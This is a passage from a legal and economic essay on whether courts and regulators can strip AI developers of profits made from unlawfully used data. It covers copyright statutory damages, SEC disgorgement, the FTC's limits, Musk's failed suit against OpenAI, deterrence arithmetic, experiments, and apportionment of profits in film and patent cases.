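The archive's owner could beat the developer's $40m of extra profit with about 53,000 eligible works at the minimum award, 1,334 at $30,000 each, or 267 at $150,000 each. But it is not always clear what counts as a work, because the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one. Ten years of a daily newspaper is about 3,650 issues. If each issue is one work, the minimum award is about $2.7m, and the developer keeps nearly all its extra profit. If each issue contains a hundred articles and each article is one work, the minimum is about $274m. The appeal court in New York, where most of the cases against OpenAI are pending, has treated a music album as one work. Several other appeal courts ask whether each part has economic value of its own.

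In *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases* (2024), Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, analysed the remedies that owners were seeking in the first 16 lawsuits against developers of generative AI. She points out that an owner qualifies for statutory damages only if she registered her copyright before the infringement began or within a short grace period after publication. Samuelson thought that the New York Times, Concord Music and the picture agency Getty Images might qualify, since they register their works regularly, but that most people in the class actions would not. An owner who registers late can still sue for her loss and the developer's profits, but these are the hardest sums to prove. Late registrants are therefore the most likely to need an economist, although they are the least able to pay for one.

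For owners who did register, Samuelson expected the total to be "staggeringly large", because developers may have used millions of works. At $150,000 each, about 6.7 million works would cost a trillion dollars. She thought awards on that scale would be hard to justify, because most of the training data came from the open internet and the owners' actual losses may be tiny or zero. Congress meant statutory damages to stand in for losses that are hard to prove, so she thought courts should use them to approximate the loss, and might award a modest multiple of it when the infringement was reckless or wilful.

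Samuelson's approach would keep most developers solvent but, like damages, could let a developer profit from unlawful copying. If a court awarded the archive's owner three times her $10m loss, the developer would still be $10m better off for having taken the archive. The statute does not require Samuelson's approach. Its only guidance is that the award should be "just", and a jury decides what that means, because the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution entitles the parties to one. A developer therefore cannot predict where its bill will fall between the lowest ordinary award and the highest, which is 200 times as large.

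That uncertainty has already affected litigation and lobbying. Complete Music Update (2025), a music business news service, attributes Anthropic's decision to settle with the authors to the risk of having to pay more than a trillion dollars. The campaign group Chamber of Progress responded by asking President Trump to oppose excessive statutory damages in court and seek changes to the law.

Some owners also claim a second kind of statutory damages, for removing copyright notices, authors' names or licence terms from their work. These damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and the owner need not have registered the copyright. Programmers who sued GitHub over Copilot, its code-suggestion tool, put their claim at more than $9bn, counting three violations for each of 1.2 million users at $2,500 per violation. Samuelson doubted that such claims would succeed, because removing a notice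 is unlawful only if it helps someone to infringe copyright or hide an infringement. All three judges who had considered the point in AI cases by February 2024 had dismissed the claims. A New York judge has since let the news site The Intercept pursue one against OpenAI.

### What a regulator may take

Copyright owners must each sue for themselves, whereas under securities law a regulator collects the profits on behalf of everyone the wrongdoer cheated. The securities approach would suit wrongs that cost millions of people a few cents each.

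Congress gave the SEC no power to seek money when it created the agency in the 1930s. From the 1970s, lower courts ordered defendants to hand over their unlawful earnings anyway, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Sripetch*. The SEC came to collect sums that often exceeded the profits and to send money to the Treasury. In 2020, *Liu* limited it to net profits, awarded for the victims. Six months later, Congress added "disgorgement" to the SEC's remedies, and the agency has since argued that it may again keep the money.

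The justices did not settle that argument in *Sripetch*, because they decided only that the SEC need not show that investors lost money. Besides the Kentucky cave case, they relied on several other old cases, including one from Washington in 1946 in which a company saved wages by using its neighbour's egg-washing machine without permission. The owner had no use for the machine at the time but still recovered the company's gain. An AI developer that trains on an archive without paying for a licence saves money in much the same way.

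The SEC must still prove that the defendant's profit came from the violation and that the violation invaded investors' rights. Sripetch had conceded the second point. Campbell, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement*, think it remains open whether the agency can take profits for technical breaches that invade no investor's rights. An AI regulator with the same power would face the same difficulty if a developer launched a model without filing a required safety report. The regulator could show a breach and a profit, but it would struggle to name anyone whose rights the developer had violated.

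According to Schulp, *Liu* also left open what a court should do when it cannot feasibly return the profits to investors, or when returning them would give a victim a windfall. Both problems would arise if a regulator took the profits of a model trained on text by millions of unidentifiable people. If courts strictly apply the rule that awards must be for victims, a developer would be safer from losing its profits the more unidentifiable people it had wronged.

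*Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026) reports that the SEC obtained orders for $10.8bn of disgorgement and interest in its 2025 financial year, although a single long-running case accounted for much of that. The SEC can also ask for civil penalties, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Newsday (2026) reported that Sripetch received a 21-month prison sentence as well as an order to repay more than $3m with interest. These further punishments can deter where taking the profit alone would only cancel the gain.

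### A judge or a jury

In his separate opinion in *Sripetch*, Justice Thomas considered who should decide whether the SEC gets the money. He compared the SEC's version of disgorgement with the remedies that courts of equity used to grant. Some of these let a claimant recover particular property that she could trace into the defendant's hands, which victims of share fraud can rarely do. Another, the accounting for profits, traditionally applied when the defendant had misused property that he held for the claimant, like the trustee who took the child's lease. The SEC is in neither position, because it has no claim to the defendant's property and he owes it no duty of loyalty.

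Thomas thought SEC disgorgement looked more like the orders common-law courts once made for defendants to pay for benefits they had unjustly received. Defendants in those courts had a jury. He added that Congress has set different time limits for disgorgement and for equitable relief. He also thought the SEC was using the remedy to fine people, since in 2024 it obtained orders for $6.1bn and returned $345m to victims. The SEC told the justices that it had collected less than the $6.1bn and earmarks 88% of what it collects for distribution.

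The federal appeals court in New Orleans agrees with Thomas on this, but the one in New York does not. *Supreme Court Reaffirms Disgorgement in Sripetch, But Jury Question Looms* (Baker and Erroll, 2026) suggests that Justice Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, may also agree with Thomas. In 2016 Gorsuch co-wrote a memorandum proposing that civil cases have a jury unless the parties waive it.

The change might matter less than it sounds. The SEC usually seeks civil penalties in the same case, which already entitles the defendant to a jury. That jury decides only whether he broke the law, and the judge sets the amounts. Foley & Lardner, which makes this point in *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026), suspects that the SEC would gladly accept juries if courts freed disgorgement from the limits of equity in return. A ruling that adopted Thomas's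 view could therefore leave defendants worse off, because it might weaken the rules that the money must go to victims and must not exceed net profit. Campbell and colleagues, however, expect that an award without those limits would look more like a penalty.

### What the FTC lost

The FTC, which ordered Everalbum and others to delete their models, once took money much as the SEC does. Its statute allowed it to ask a court for a "permanent injunction" against deceptive practices, and for about four decades judges read that phrase as also letting them order repayment. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the phrase does not give courts that power.

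The case concerned Scott Tucker, whose companies made short-term loans on misleading terms. Customers expected to pay a fixed charge, but the companies kept renewing the loans and collecting more. A trial judge had ordered Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27bn in restitution and disgorgement. Justice Breyer, writing for the Court, reasoned that an injunction concerns future conduct, while an order to repay money concerns the past. He added that Congress had written a separate section setting conditions for monetary relief, which the FTC could not avoid by asking for an injunction.

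That separate section is now the agency's main way to recover money for consumers. The FTC can go straight to court under it if a company has broken one of the agency's specific rules against unfair or deceptive practices. Otherwise it must first win a case before the agency and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC must sue within three years of the violation. The court may order only what is needed to redress consumers' injuries, so the award is based on their loss, not the company's gain.

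A developer that deceives adults about what it will do with their photos may therefore owe the FTC nothing for a first offence, unless it also breaks a specific rule or statute. If it later breaks an order it has signed, the FTC can seek penalties. The children's privacy rule allows penalties for a first offence, which helps explain why WW and Edmodo had to pay while Everalbum and Rite Aid did not. A company can still agree to pay, as Avast did, but the FTC has less bargaining power than before 2021. In July 2021 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restore the lost power, but the Senate did not take it up.

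### When damages are good enough

Individuals who want a company's profits from their personal data rely mainly on state law. The federal appeals court that covers California decided the leading case, *In re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation*, in 2020. Facebook had used its buttons on other companies' websites to record which pages people visited, even after they had logged out of Facebook. It then used the records to sell advertising.

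The judges held that California law gives people a stake in profits that a company earns unjustly from their data, whether or not they suffered a matching loss. The users could therefore bring their case in federal court. To support their claim to a stake, they had offered evidence that browsing histories have a market price, including a study that valued one at $52 a year. But the judges decided only that the case could go ahead. No court calculated Facebook's profits, because the company settled for $90m in 2022 and agreed to delete the data.

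Two months after the Facebook ruling, the same appeal court made such profits harder to recover. In *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), Kathleen Sonner sued on behalf of people who bought Joint Juice, a drink that Premier advertised as good for the joints. Shortly before trial she dropped her claim for damages and asked only for restitution of $32m, so that a judge would decide the case without a jury. The appeal court held that federal courts must apply the traditional rule, which allows such restitution only when damages are inadequate, even to claims under state law. Sonner had asked for the same $32m in damages and could not explain why damages would have been inadequate, so she lost the claim.

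The two decisions are compatible. A person with no provable loss can argue that damages are inadequate because she would receive nothing, whereas a person who can prove a substantial loss may receive only damages. *Sonner* did not decide the intermediate case, in which damages are available but much smaller than the company's gain. In the archive example, a judge who thinks $10m is adequate would let the developer keep its extra $30m, but a judge who thinks the claimant is also entitled to the gain would not. A defendant can also argue that a privacy statute with a fixed sum per violation already provides an adequate legal remedy.

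The adequate-remedy rule is less of an obstacle for copyright owners, because the Copyright Act lets them recover the infringer's profits. Claimants under state law can sometimes avoid the rule by suing in a state court. Sonner did so after losing in federal court, and in 2022 the federal appeal judges declined to stop her. But defendants can often move large class actions into federal court. Even a claimant who gets past the rule depends on the judge's discretion. In *Rodriguez v. Google*, a later privacy case, a jury awarded damages and the judge then refused to add the company's profits.

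### Too late

Elon Musk's claim against OpenAI, the largest so far for an AI developer's profits, failed because he brought it too late. Musk gave OpenAI about $38m in its early years, when it was a nonprofit. He later sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust, that the defendants had broken it by turning OpenAI into a money-making business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, for helping them.

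Musk's economist, Paul Wazzan, estimated the gains at $65.5bn to $109.43bn for OpenAI and $13.3bn to $25.06bn for Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The trial of the century* (2026). The upper estimates total about $134bn, roughly 3,500 times what Musk had given. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk asked for the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, so the usual objection that the claimant would receive a windfall did not apply.

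Courts treat the label "unjust enrichment" flexibly. Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it as a separate claim against Microsoft but allowed Musk to seek the same money as a remedy if he proved that Microsoft had helped with the breach, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026). She also divided the trial in two. A jury would advise her on the defendants' liability, and, as Local News Matters reported, she would then decide the remedy without the jury.

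On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once and ended the remedy hearings that had already begun, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026). No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust or whether Wazzan's method of calculating the gain was sound.

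The deadline differed by claim. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 for breach of trust, 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment and 14 November 2021 for the third claim. Musk sued in federal court on 5 August 2024, so he had three years to bring the first claim and apparently only two for the second. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) reports that his lawyer said there were strong grounds for appeal and that Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality". The jury's verdict was advisory. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law for *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, which reviews the judge's decision instead.

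Time limits are especially important for claims to profits, because the award grows with the defendant's success. If OpenAI had failed, Musk would have had no gains to claim. Without a deadline, a claimant in that position would have a reason to wait, at no risk to herself, while the developer invests, and to sue only if the wrong makes money. But a deadline also helps developers that keep their training data secret, since an owner can't sue over copying she doesn't know about.

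Copyright law is fairly generous to owners whose work was copied in secret. An owner has three years to sue, and most federal appeals courts start the clock when she discovered the infringement or should have discovered it. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that an owner who sues in time under that rule can recover money for much earlier infringements. In April 2025 Judge Stein refused to dismiss the New York Times's older claims against OpenAI, which had argued that the newspaper should have known about the copying more than three years before it sued. The SEC has five or ten years to seek disgorgement, depending on the violation.

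Because disgorgement is an equitable remedy, a claimant who sues in time can still lose through her own misconduct. Claimants seeking ordinary damages seldom face this defence. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that OpenAI had also accused Musk of "unclean hands", citing his efforts to hire away its employees for a rival AI business, but the jury did not need to consider that defence.

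### England and Germany

In England and Germany an infringer's profits are an established measure in copyright cases, and the owner need not first show that damages would be inadequate. An English court can make the infringer disclose its figures before the owner chooses between damages and an account of profits. Unlike in the United States, she cannot have both. In the archive example she would take the $40m and give up the $10m. A German owner can measure her claim by her own lost profit, a reasonable licence fee or the infringer's profit, provided that the infringer was at least negligent. Germany's highest civil court made claims to the infringer's profit much more valuable in 2000, when it stopped infringers from deducting general overheads. To deduct engineers' salaries and computing bills in a German court, a developer would have to show which of them belonged directly to the infringing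 model, whereas under *Liu* an American defendant can deduct its legitimate expenses.

An owner in either country still has to prove an infringement there, and courts have so far reached different conclusions on AI. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics its models had memorised and owed damages to GEMA, a music-rights society. The same month, the High Court in London ruled that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of the Getty photographs used to train it. Getty had already dropped its claim over the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

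## Deterrence when some wrongs are never caught

An owner who lacks evidence of the training, as Getty did in London, never gets to choose between damages and profits, and developers know this when they decide whether to take the data. A developer pays only if the owner discovers the copying, sues in time, wins and collects, and these chances multiply. If the chance of discovery is 70%, the chance of then suing in time is 80% and the chance of then winning and collecting is 60%, the developer has about a one in three chance of paying.

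Merschat, in *(Dis)Incentivizing Securities Fraud*, cites a 2024 estimate that about 33% of corporate frauds are discovered, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%. The figure may not hold for AI. Anyone can test whether a public chatbot repeats a newspaper's articles, but outsiders have little to examine when a company trains a model on customers' records for its own use.

### How likely payment must be

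Let *G* be the developer's profit if it breaks the law, *L* its profit if it obeys, *p* the chance that it has to pay, and *R* the sum it then pays. Suppose the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. Breaking the law earns it *G* − *pR* on average, so it obeys when

*G* − *pR* ≤ *L*, or equivalently *pR* ≥ *G* − *L*.

The expected payment must be at least as large as the extra profit from breaking the law. Each remedy puts a different sum in place of *R*:

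- If the court awards damages for a loss of *H*, the developer obeys when *pH* ≥ *G* − *L*.
- If the court takes the extra profit, *R* is *G* − *L*, and the condition holds only when *p* is 1.
- If the court takes the whole profit, *R* is *G*, and the developer obeys when *p* ≥ 1 − *L*/*G*.
- If the court takes a multiple of the extra profit, the multiple must be at least 1/*p*.

In the archive example, *G* is $100m, *L* is $60m and the owner's loss is $10m. The table shows the average value of the unlawful course when the developer has a 50% chance of having to pay.

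| What the court orders | Payment | Unlawful course is worth | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | $10m | $95m | Even certainty is not enough |
| The extra profit | $40m | $80m | 100% |
| Damages plus the extra profit | $50m | $75m | 80% |
| Twice the extra profit | $80m | $60m | 50% |
| All the profit | $100m | $50m | 40% |
| Three times the extra profit | $120m | $40m | 33% |

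The lawful course is worth $60m, so the first three remedies fail to deter a developer with an even chance of being made to pay. Taking away the extra profit fails unless payment is certain. A developer with a 95% chance of being made to pay would still expect to be $2m better off for taking the archive. American copyright law deters better because it can add the extra profit to a separate loss, but in this example it works only if at least four wrongs in five end in payment.

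Taking all the profit deters at a much lower chance of having to pay, because the developer also risks the $60m it could have earned lawfully. This advantage depends on how good the lawful alternative was. If the developer could have earned $90m lawfully, a 10% chance of losing all $100m would be enough to deter it. If it could have earned only $20m, the chance would have to be 80%. For a company with no lawful business, the whole profit is the same as the extra profit, so taking it deters only if the company is certain to pay.

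A developer also avoids paying when a court holds that its copying was fair use. That lowers *p*, but it isn't a failure of enforcement. If courts raised awards to make up for such cases, they would discourage copying that the law allows. The argument for larger awards applies only to wrongs that owners never discover or cannot prove.

### When the harm exceeds the profit

Suppose the owner's loss is $200m instead of $10m. Damages now deter the developer if it has at least a 20% chance of paying, while disgorgement still requires at least a 40% chance. At a 30% chance, the developer would expect to pay $60m in damages and keep $40m, so it would obey the law. Under disgorgement, it would expect to pay $30m and keep $70m, so it would take the archive.

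In general, the remedy that takes the larger sum deters at lower odds of being caught. Damages therefore deter better than taking all the profit whenever the loss exceeds that profit, as it might when a model reveals patients' records. But Shavell's point about companies that cannot pay implies that this advantage disappears if the developer has only the $100m it earned.

When a developer is very unlikely to have to pay, neither disgorgement nor damages deters it. If the chance of paying is one in ten, the court would have to order $400m to deter the developer from taking an extra $40m.

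### Delay, costs and concealment

The calculation assumes that the court can take everything the developer gains. But if litigation lasts five years, the developer may use that time to build a market lead. Suppose this lead is worth $20m on top of the $100m profit and the court does not take it. Then even the threat of losing the whole $100m deters only if the chance of paying is at least 60%. If the chance is 50%, the developer would expect to end up with $70m, compared with the $60m it would earn lawfully.

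Delay also makes the payment cheaper. For a company that can earn 10% a year on its money, paying $100m in five years costs about $62m today, so the chance of paying would have to be about 64% instead of 40% to deter it. Interest at 6% a year, the rate in the Kentucky cave case, would lower that to roughly 50%.

The developer's own legal costs add to deterrence. If there is an even chance that a court will take the extra profit and nothing more, the developer expects to gain $20m by breaking the law, so an unavoidable legal bill of $20m would be enough to deter it. But the owner also has to pay lawyers, and an owner who expects to spend more than she would recover will not sue, which lowers *p*.

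Many companies also dislike risk and would give up some average profit for a safer outcome, which strengthens the deterrent effect of taking all the profit. At a 30% chance of paying, the unlawful course is worth $70m on average, but a cautious developer might still prefer a certain $60m to the risk of ending up with nothing. Risk aversion adds no deterrence when the court takes only the extra profit, because the developer then keeps at least the $60m it would have earned lawfully.

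The developer can also reduce its chance of having to pay, for example by deleting records of its training data or buying the data through an intermediary. A reduction of ten percentage points is worth $10m to it if its whole profit is at stake, $4m if only the extra profit is at stake, and $1m under damages. Larger awards therefore make concealment more attractive, although they also give owners a better reason to investigate.

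### Left on the fence

Even if the developer is certain to lose the extra profit, it ends up with $60m whether or not it breaks the law. Huang named this the equipoise effect. In *The Equipoise Effect*, he writes that the remedy only puts the wrongdoer "on the fence", so anything else she cares about can determine whether she breaks the law.

Huang describes an advertising agency that breaks its contract with one client to take a better-paid job from another. A court takes the extra profit, but the agency keeps its relationship with the second client, a growing business it has hoped for years to work with. Frank Snepp, the former CIA officer who lost the earnings from his book, might have published it for recognition or out of a sense of public duty even if he had known he would lose the money. Similarly, a developer might want to release a strong model to attract engineers and investors,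 and it would keep those benefits after handing over its profit.

The expense and embarrassment of a lawsuit also discourage wrongdoing, and a company may hate giving a windfall to a rival. Huang accepts that these deterrents often tip the balance towards obeying the law, but he doubts that courts should rely on them, because they may be "uncalibrated and arbitrary in magnitude".

A court can let the claimant choose the larger of her loss and the defendant's gain. Suppose the developer thinks the archive owner is equally likely to lose $10m or $60m. The owner would take the developer's $40m of extra profit in the first case and $60m in damages in the second. The developer would therefore expect to pay $50m for an extra $40m, and would leave the archive alone. But Huang's reasoning assumes that the developer always pays. If it had only a 50% chance of having to pay, it would expect to pay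 $25m and would take the archive. The chance of having to pay must again be above 80% to deter it.

Huang also considers wrongs that the authorities often miss. In his example, a producer sells spinach without checking it for bacteria, and investigators trace contaminated food to its source only a third of the time. When they do, the victims recover their losses. To make up for the missed cases, a regulator would normally add a penalty of twice those losses. Huang shows that it can add twice the producer's savings instead. If the producer saves *g* and causes harm of *h*, it pays (*h* + 2*g*)/3 on average and keeps (*g* − *h*)/3. That is positive only when the savings exceed the harm, so the producer makes the same choice as if it always paid for the harm.

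Under this penalty, the developer in the archive example would still go ahead. If caught, it would pay $90m, which is the owner's $10m loss plus twice the $40m extra profit. With a one in three chance of being caught, it would expect to pay $30m and come out $10m ahead on average. If the owner's loss were $50m, the developer would expect to pay about $43m, more than its extra profit, and would obey the law. The method suits people who want to stop harmful takings but let worthwhile ones continue.

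Huang would apply the same approach when victims never sue. If only a tenth of them claim, a regulator could take nine-tenths of the company's gain and let the claimants' damages cover the rest. American judges have already approved taking a fraction of the profit, in antitrust settlements that took 22% and 25% of a defendant's gain.

These adjustments become more complicated when larger wrongs are easier to notice. A developer that copies a whole newspaper archive is more likely to attract attention than one that copies a few hundred articles. A single multiplier based on the average chance of being caught would be too high for the first developer and too low for the second.

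### What people do in experiments

Deterrence is hard to study by observing companies, because places with different remedies also differ in other ways. Some researchers have therefore tested remedies in games played for money. Eisenberg and Engel (2014), in *Assuring Civil Damages Adequately Deter*, had players choose how much money to contribute to something that benefited their whole group. Players who kept their money while the others contributed represented people who break the law and benefit from everyone else obeying it.

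In each round of Eisenberg and Engel's experiment, a random draw decided whether a player could claim damages from another. They limited the claim to the harm to an individual in one version, the harm to the group (as in a class action) in another, and treble damages in a third. They also varied the chance of a claim in the first two versions.

Damages for an individual's harm slowed the decline in contributions but did not stop it. Damages for the group's harm kept contributions stable if the chance of having to pay was high enough, and treble damages kept them stable too. The formula, which multiplies the size of the payment by its likelihood, broadly predicts this. The results also held when claimants could have the money forfeited instead of keeping it.

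Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020), in *Fines versus Damages*, tested whether it matters who receives the money. Their main experiment in Bonn had 308 participants, nearly all of them students. Each earned 750 points by counting zeros in tables, and half then decided how many points to spend on trying to prevent an accident that would cost another participant 300 points. The accident was certain if they spent nothing, and spending the maximum of 240 points cut the chance to 20%.

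After an accident, the person responsible paid nothing, paid 270 points to the victim, or paid 270 points as a fine that went to a charity. Someone who cared only about her own money would spend nothing in the first case and 45 points in the other two.

| What happened after an accident | Average spent on prevention |
|---|---|
| No payment | 49 points |
| Fine of 270 points to charity | 99 points |
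| Damages of 270 points to the victim | 125 points |

The fine and the damages cost the same, so the formula predicts no difference. Baumann and colleagues found that the gap depended on the fines going to charity. When they shared the fines among all the participants instead, people spent 116 points on average under fines and 106 under damages, a difference too small to be meaningful. Apparently an accident seemed less bad when the money went to a good cause. If so, giving a developer's profits to charity, as Musk proposed in his case against OpenAI, might weaken deterrence a little, though company directors may care less than students about who receives the money.

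Two-thirds of the participants who would not have had to pay anything after an accident still spent something to prevent one. Many people evidently avoid harming others even when they would not have to pay for the harm, and the formula does not account for this.

In an experiment reported in *Retaliation, Remedies, and Contracts*, Mittlaender and Buskens (2019) had sellers promise to sell for 20 a good worth 30 to the buyer. In some rounds the seller's costs then rose, and in others someone else offered a higher price. Buyers often paid to punish sellers who broke their promise for profit, but almost never punished those who did so to avoid a large loss. When buyers could claim damages for their expected profit, far fewer retaliated.

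People therefore seem to resent the gain more than the broken promise, which supports the intuition behind disgorgement. But ordinary damages satisfied most victims. Damages may also remove a deterrent, because a seller who expects to pay them has less reason to fear revenge. In *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement*, Kube found a similar trade-off with legal penalties too weak to deter by themselves. The penalties partly replaced the players' punishment of one another, but overall compliance still rose.

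Wilkinson-Ryan's *Demand for Breach* measured how people's willingness to break an agreement changed with the money at stake. Participants wanted a substantial premium to do it. A person with such scruples would obey the law even if courts took only the extra profit and sometimes failed to catch the violation. It is less clear that scruples would outweigh an expected gain of $20m in a company whose managers answer to investors.

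In the experiments by Eisenberg and Engel, Baumann and colleagues, and Mittlaender and Buskens, payments depended on the victim's loss or were fixed in advance. None tested disgorgement, so they cannot show whether people break the law more often when they risk only their extra profit. A direct test would compare losing the extra profit with losing the whole profit, while keeping the chance of being caught the same.

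### Charging a multiple of the profit

A court that wants to make up for undetected wrongs can divide the extra profit by the chance that a wrongdoer pays, as Cooter and Porat proposed for accidents. But equity does not impose penalties, so American judges generally need a statute before they can order a multiple of the gain. Some statutes allow this. Insider traders, for example, can face a civil penalty of up to three times their profit on top of disgorgement. The maximum total, four times the gain, is enough to deter if at least a quarter of offenders pay.

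For most other securities violations, the SEC can seek a penalty of up to the defendant's gross gain or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. Ignoring expenses, disgorgement plus the maximum penalty takes about twice the gain, which deters only if at least half of offenders pay. Merschat argues that judges would have to impose two or three times the maximum penalty to make up for fraud that goes undetected. In practice, they typically impose less than 70% of the maximum, and in many cases less than 10%.

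Merschat also describes a company that was caught and may still have profited. The SEC sought $876m from Ripple Labs, which had sold its cryptocurrency to institutions at undisclosed discounts. In 2024 Judge Analisa Torres refused to order disgorgement, because she considered the harm to investors speculative, and imposed a $125m penalty. If the SEC's figure was right, Ripple kept about $751m. *Sripetch* has since established that the SEC need not show that investors lost money.

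A multiple works only if it matches the chance that a developer will have to pay. If a court doubles the extra profit because it thinks half of all developers pay, but only a third do, the archive developer expects to pay about $27m and still gains. A fixed multiple also favours developers that hide their conduct well, because one with a 10% chance of paying would need a multiple of ten.

The *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025, would let people sue anyone who uses their data without express prior consent, including to train generative AI. It covers personal information and copyrighted work that an individual has created, even if she never registered the copyright. A successful claimant could recover the greatest of her actual damages, three times the profits from using her data, and $1,000.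 She could also seek punitive damages, an injunction and legal fees.

Three times the archive developer's extra profit would be $120m, which is enough to deter if the chance of having to pay is at least one in three. But the bill does not specify whether "profits" means the extra profit or the total profit. Three times the total profit of $100m would deter even if the chance were only about 13%. The bill also appears to exclude companies that own archives, because it gives individuals the right to sue.

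For personal data, the $1,000 minimum would matter far more than the multiple. In the earlier example, a company earned $40m from the data of 50 million people, or 80 cents each. Three times 80 cents is $2.40, so every claimant would choose the $1,000. The company would lose its whole gain if 40,000 people, fewer than one in a thousand, won their claims. If all 50 million won, it would owe $50bn.

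The bill would also make payment more likely by stopping companies from using contract terms to force people into arbitration or keep them out of class actions. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, published by Senator Hawley's office, quotes Blumenthal as saying that consumers needed legal tools of their own, "not relying on government enforcement alone".

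The bill's drawback is that it has no exception for fair use or honest mistakes. A developer that trained on public web pages would need express consent from everyone whose data they contained, no matter how useful the model or how small the harm. The wtfvote.us tracker page *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

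## Tracing profits to the data that was taken

A court that takes a developer's extra profit, or three times that profit, must first work out how much of the money came from the unlawful data. Courts can't divide the profit on a film, a machine or a language model with a survey, as in the Kentucky cave case, so they estimate the shares. A developer that expects a low estimate has little reason to fear losing its profits.

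### A fifth of a film

*Dishonored Lady*, a play copyrighted in 1930, retold the story of Madeleine Smith, who stood trial in Scotland in 1857 for murdering her lover. The film studio Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer (MGM) negotiated to buy the film rights for $30,000, but the talks failed. MGM then made *Letty Lynton*, a film on the same subject. Anyone was free to use the facts of the trial, but the studio had also deliberately copied the play. The film made a net profit of $587,604.

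The trial judge thought the play's owners deserved at most a quarter of the profits, but believed that precedent required him to give them everything. The appeal court overruled the precedent and awarded a fifth, about $117,500. The US Supreme Court approved that share in *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corp* (1940). Chief Justice Hughes reasoned that the statute covered only the profits made "from such infringement", and that taking more would be a penalty, even if the copying was deliberate.

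MGM's witnesses, who knew the film business, put the play's contribution to the film's profits at between 5% and 12%, and one thought it had contributed nothing. They pointed out that cinemas had booked the film on the strength of its star's name, before MGM used the title. The owners called no witnesses to contradict them. The appeal judges distrusted such confident opinions and wanted a figure that could not be too small, so they chose a generous estimate of 20%. They gave MGM credit for what it had paid for, such as actors, scenery and directors, but not for its reputation.

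The owners' lawyer objected that a studio allowed to keep 80% of its gains after eight years of litigation had little reason to deal with authors. MGM still paid $117,500, more than the $30,000 it would have paid for the rights. But if MGM had expected to owe $117,500, copying would have been cheaper on average whenever its chance of having to pay was below about one in four.

Earlier courts had sometimes awarded the copyright owner the infringer's entire profit. The Supreme Court did so in a nineteenth-century case in which a publisher had scattered household recipes from a copyrighted book through its own books so thoroughly that nobody could separate them from the rest. In *Sheldon* the justices kept the principle that an infringer who mixes its own gains with someone else's, and cannot separate them, must bear the consequences.

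An AI developer would argue that its model is like the film, and an owner that it is like the recipe book. The developer has the stronger argument against a single owner, because much of the recipe book was copied from one source, whereas one newspaper supplies a tiny part of a model's training data. But *Sheldon* does not help a developer that offers no evidence, because the Copyright Act now requires the infringer to prove how much of its profit came from something other than the copied work.

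### Why patent law gave up on profits

Until 1946, the owner of an American patent could recover both its own losses and the infringer's profits. The Supreme Court recounted in *General Motors Corp. v. Devex Corp.* (1983) that Congress then removed the recovery of infringers' profits from the statute. The Court also noted that calculating those profits had often required long litigation.

Old patent cases show how hard it can be to trace profit to one part of a product. *Apportionment of Lost Profits in Contemporary Patent Damages Cases* (Bensen, 2005) describes a 1921 dispute over a tyre with a patented anti-skid tread. The infringer also sold an otherwise identical tyre without the tread, so the court could subtract the profit on that tyre from the profit on the infringing one. Few owners had such a comparison. In 1914 an appeal court had to divide the profit on a blueprint machine when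 the patent covered only its lamp control. The infringer's manager suggested splitting the profit equally among four components. The judges thought this method arbitrary but reasonable. They counted two components instead of four and awarded half the profit. An owner who could not divide the profit at all might get only a token sum.

The legislative record only partly supports the common claim that Congress abolished profits because apportionment had failed. A letter that the bill's sponsor put into the Congressional Record complained of "the impossible problem of how to apportion profits". According to Bensen, Congress was also worried that a patent owner who wanted only a royalty first had to go through a full accounting of the infringer's profits. The House committee wrote that the bill would not prevent owners from recovering profits as part of their general damages. However, *The Computation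 of Damages in Patent Infringement Actions* (Pincus, 1991) quotes a passage in which the committees gave the bill's object as general damages "rather than profits and damages".

The matter was settled only in 1964, when four Supreme Court justices read the statute as abolishing awards of the infringer's profits and the lower courts followed them. Congress certainly thought profits were too troublesome to calculate in every case, but it is less clear whether it meant to ban such awards.

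Patent owners now receive damages that must at least equal a reasonable royalty, but this did not make their cases quick. Devex sued General Motors in 1956 over a process for lubricating car parts as a press shaped them, and the Supreme Court decided the last issue, interest, 27 years later. By then the interest, about $11.0m, exceeded the royalty of $8.8m. Setting the royalty also meant imagining a negotiation that never took place. Pincus quotes the federal patent appeal court describing this method as one of "fantasy and flexibility". A court that awards a hypothetical licence fee instead of profits does not have to divide the profits, but it still has to guess the fee.

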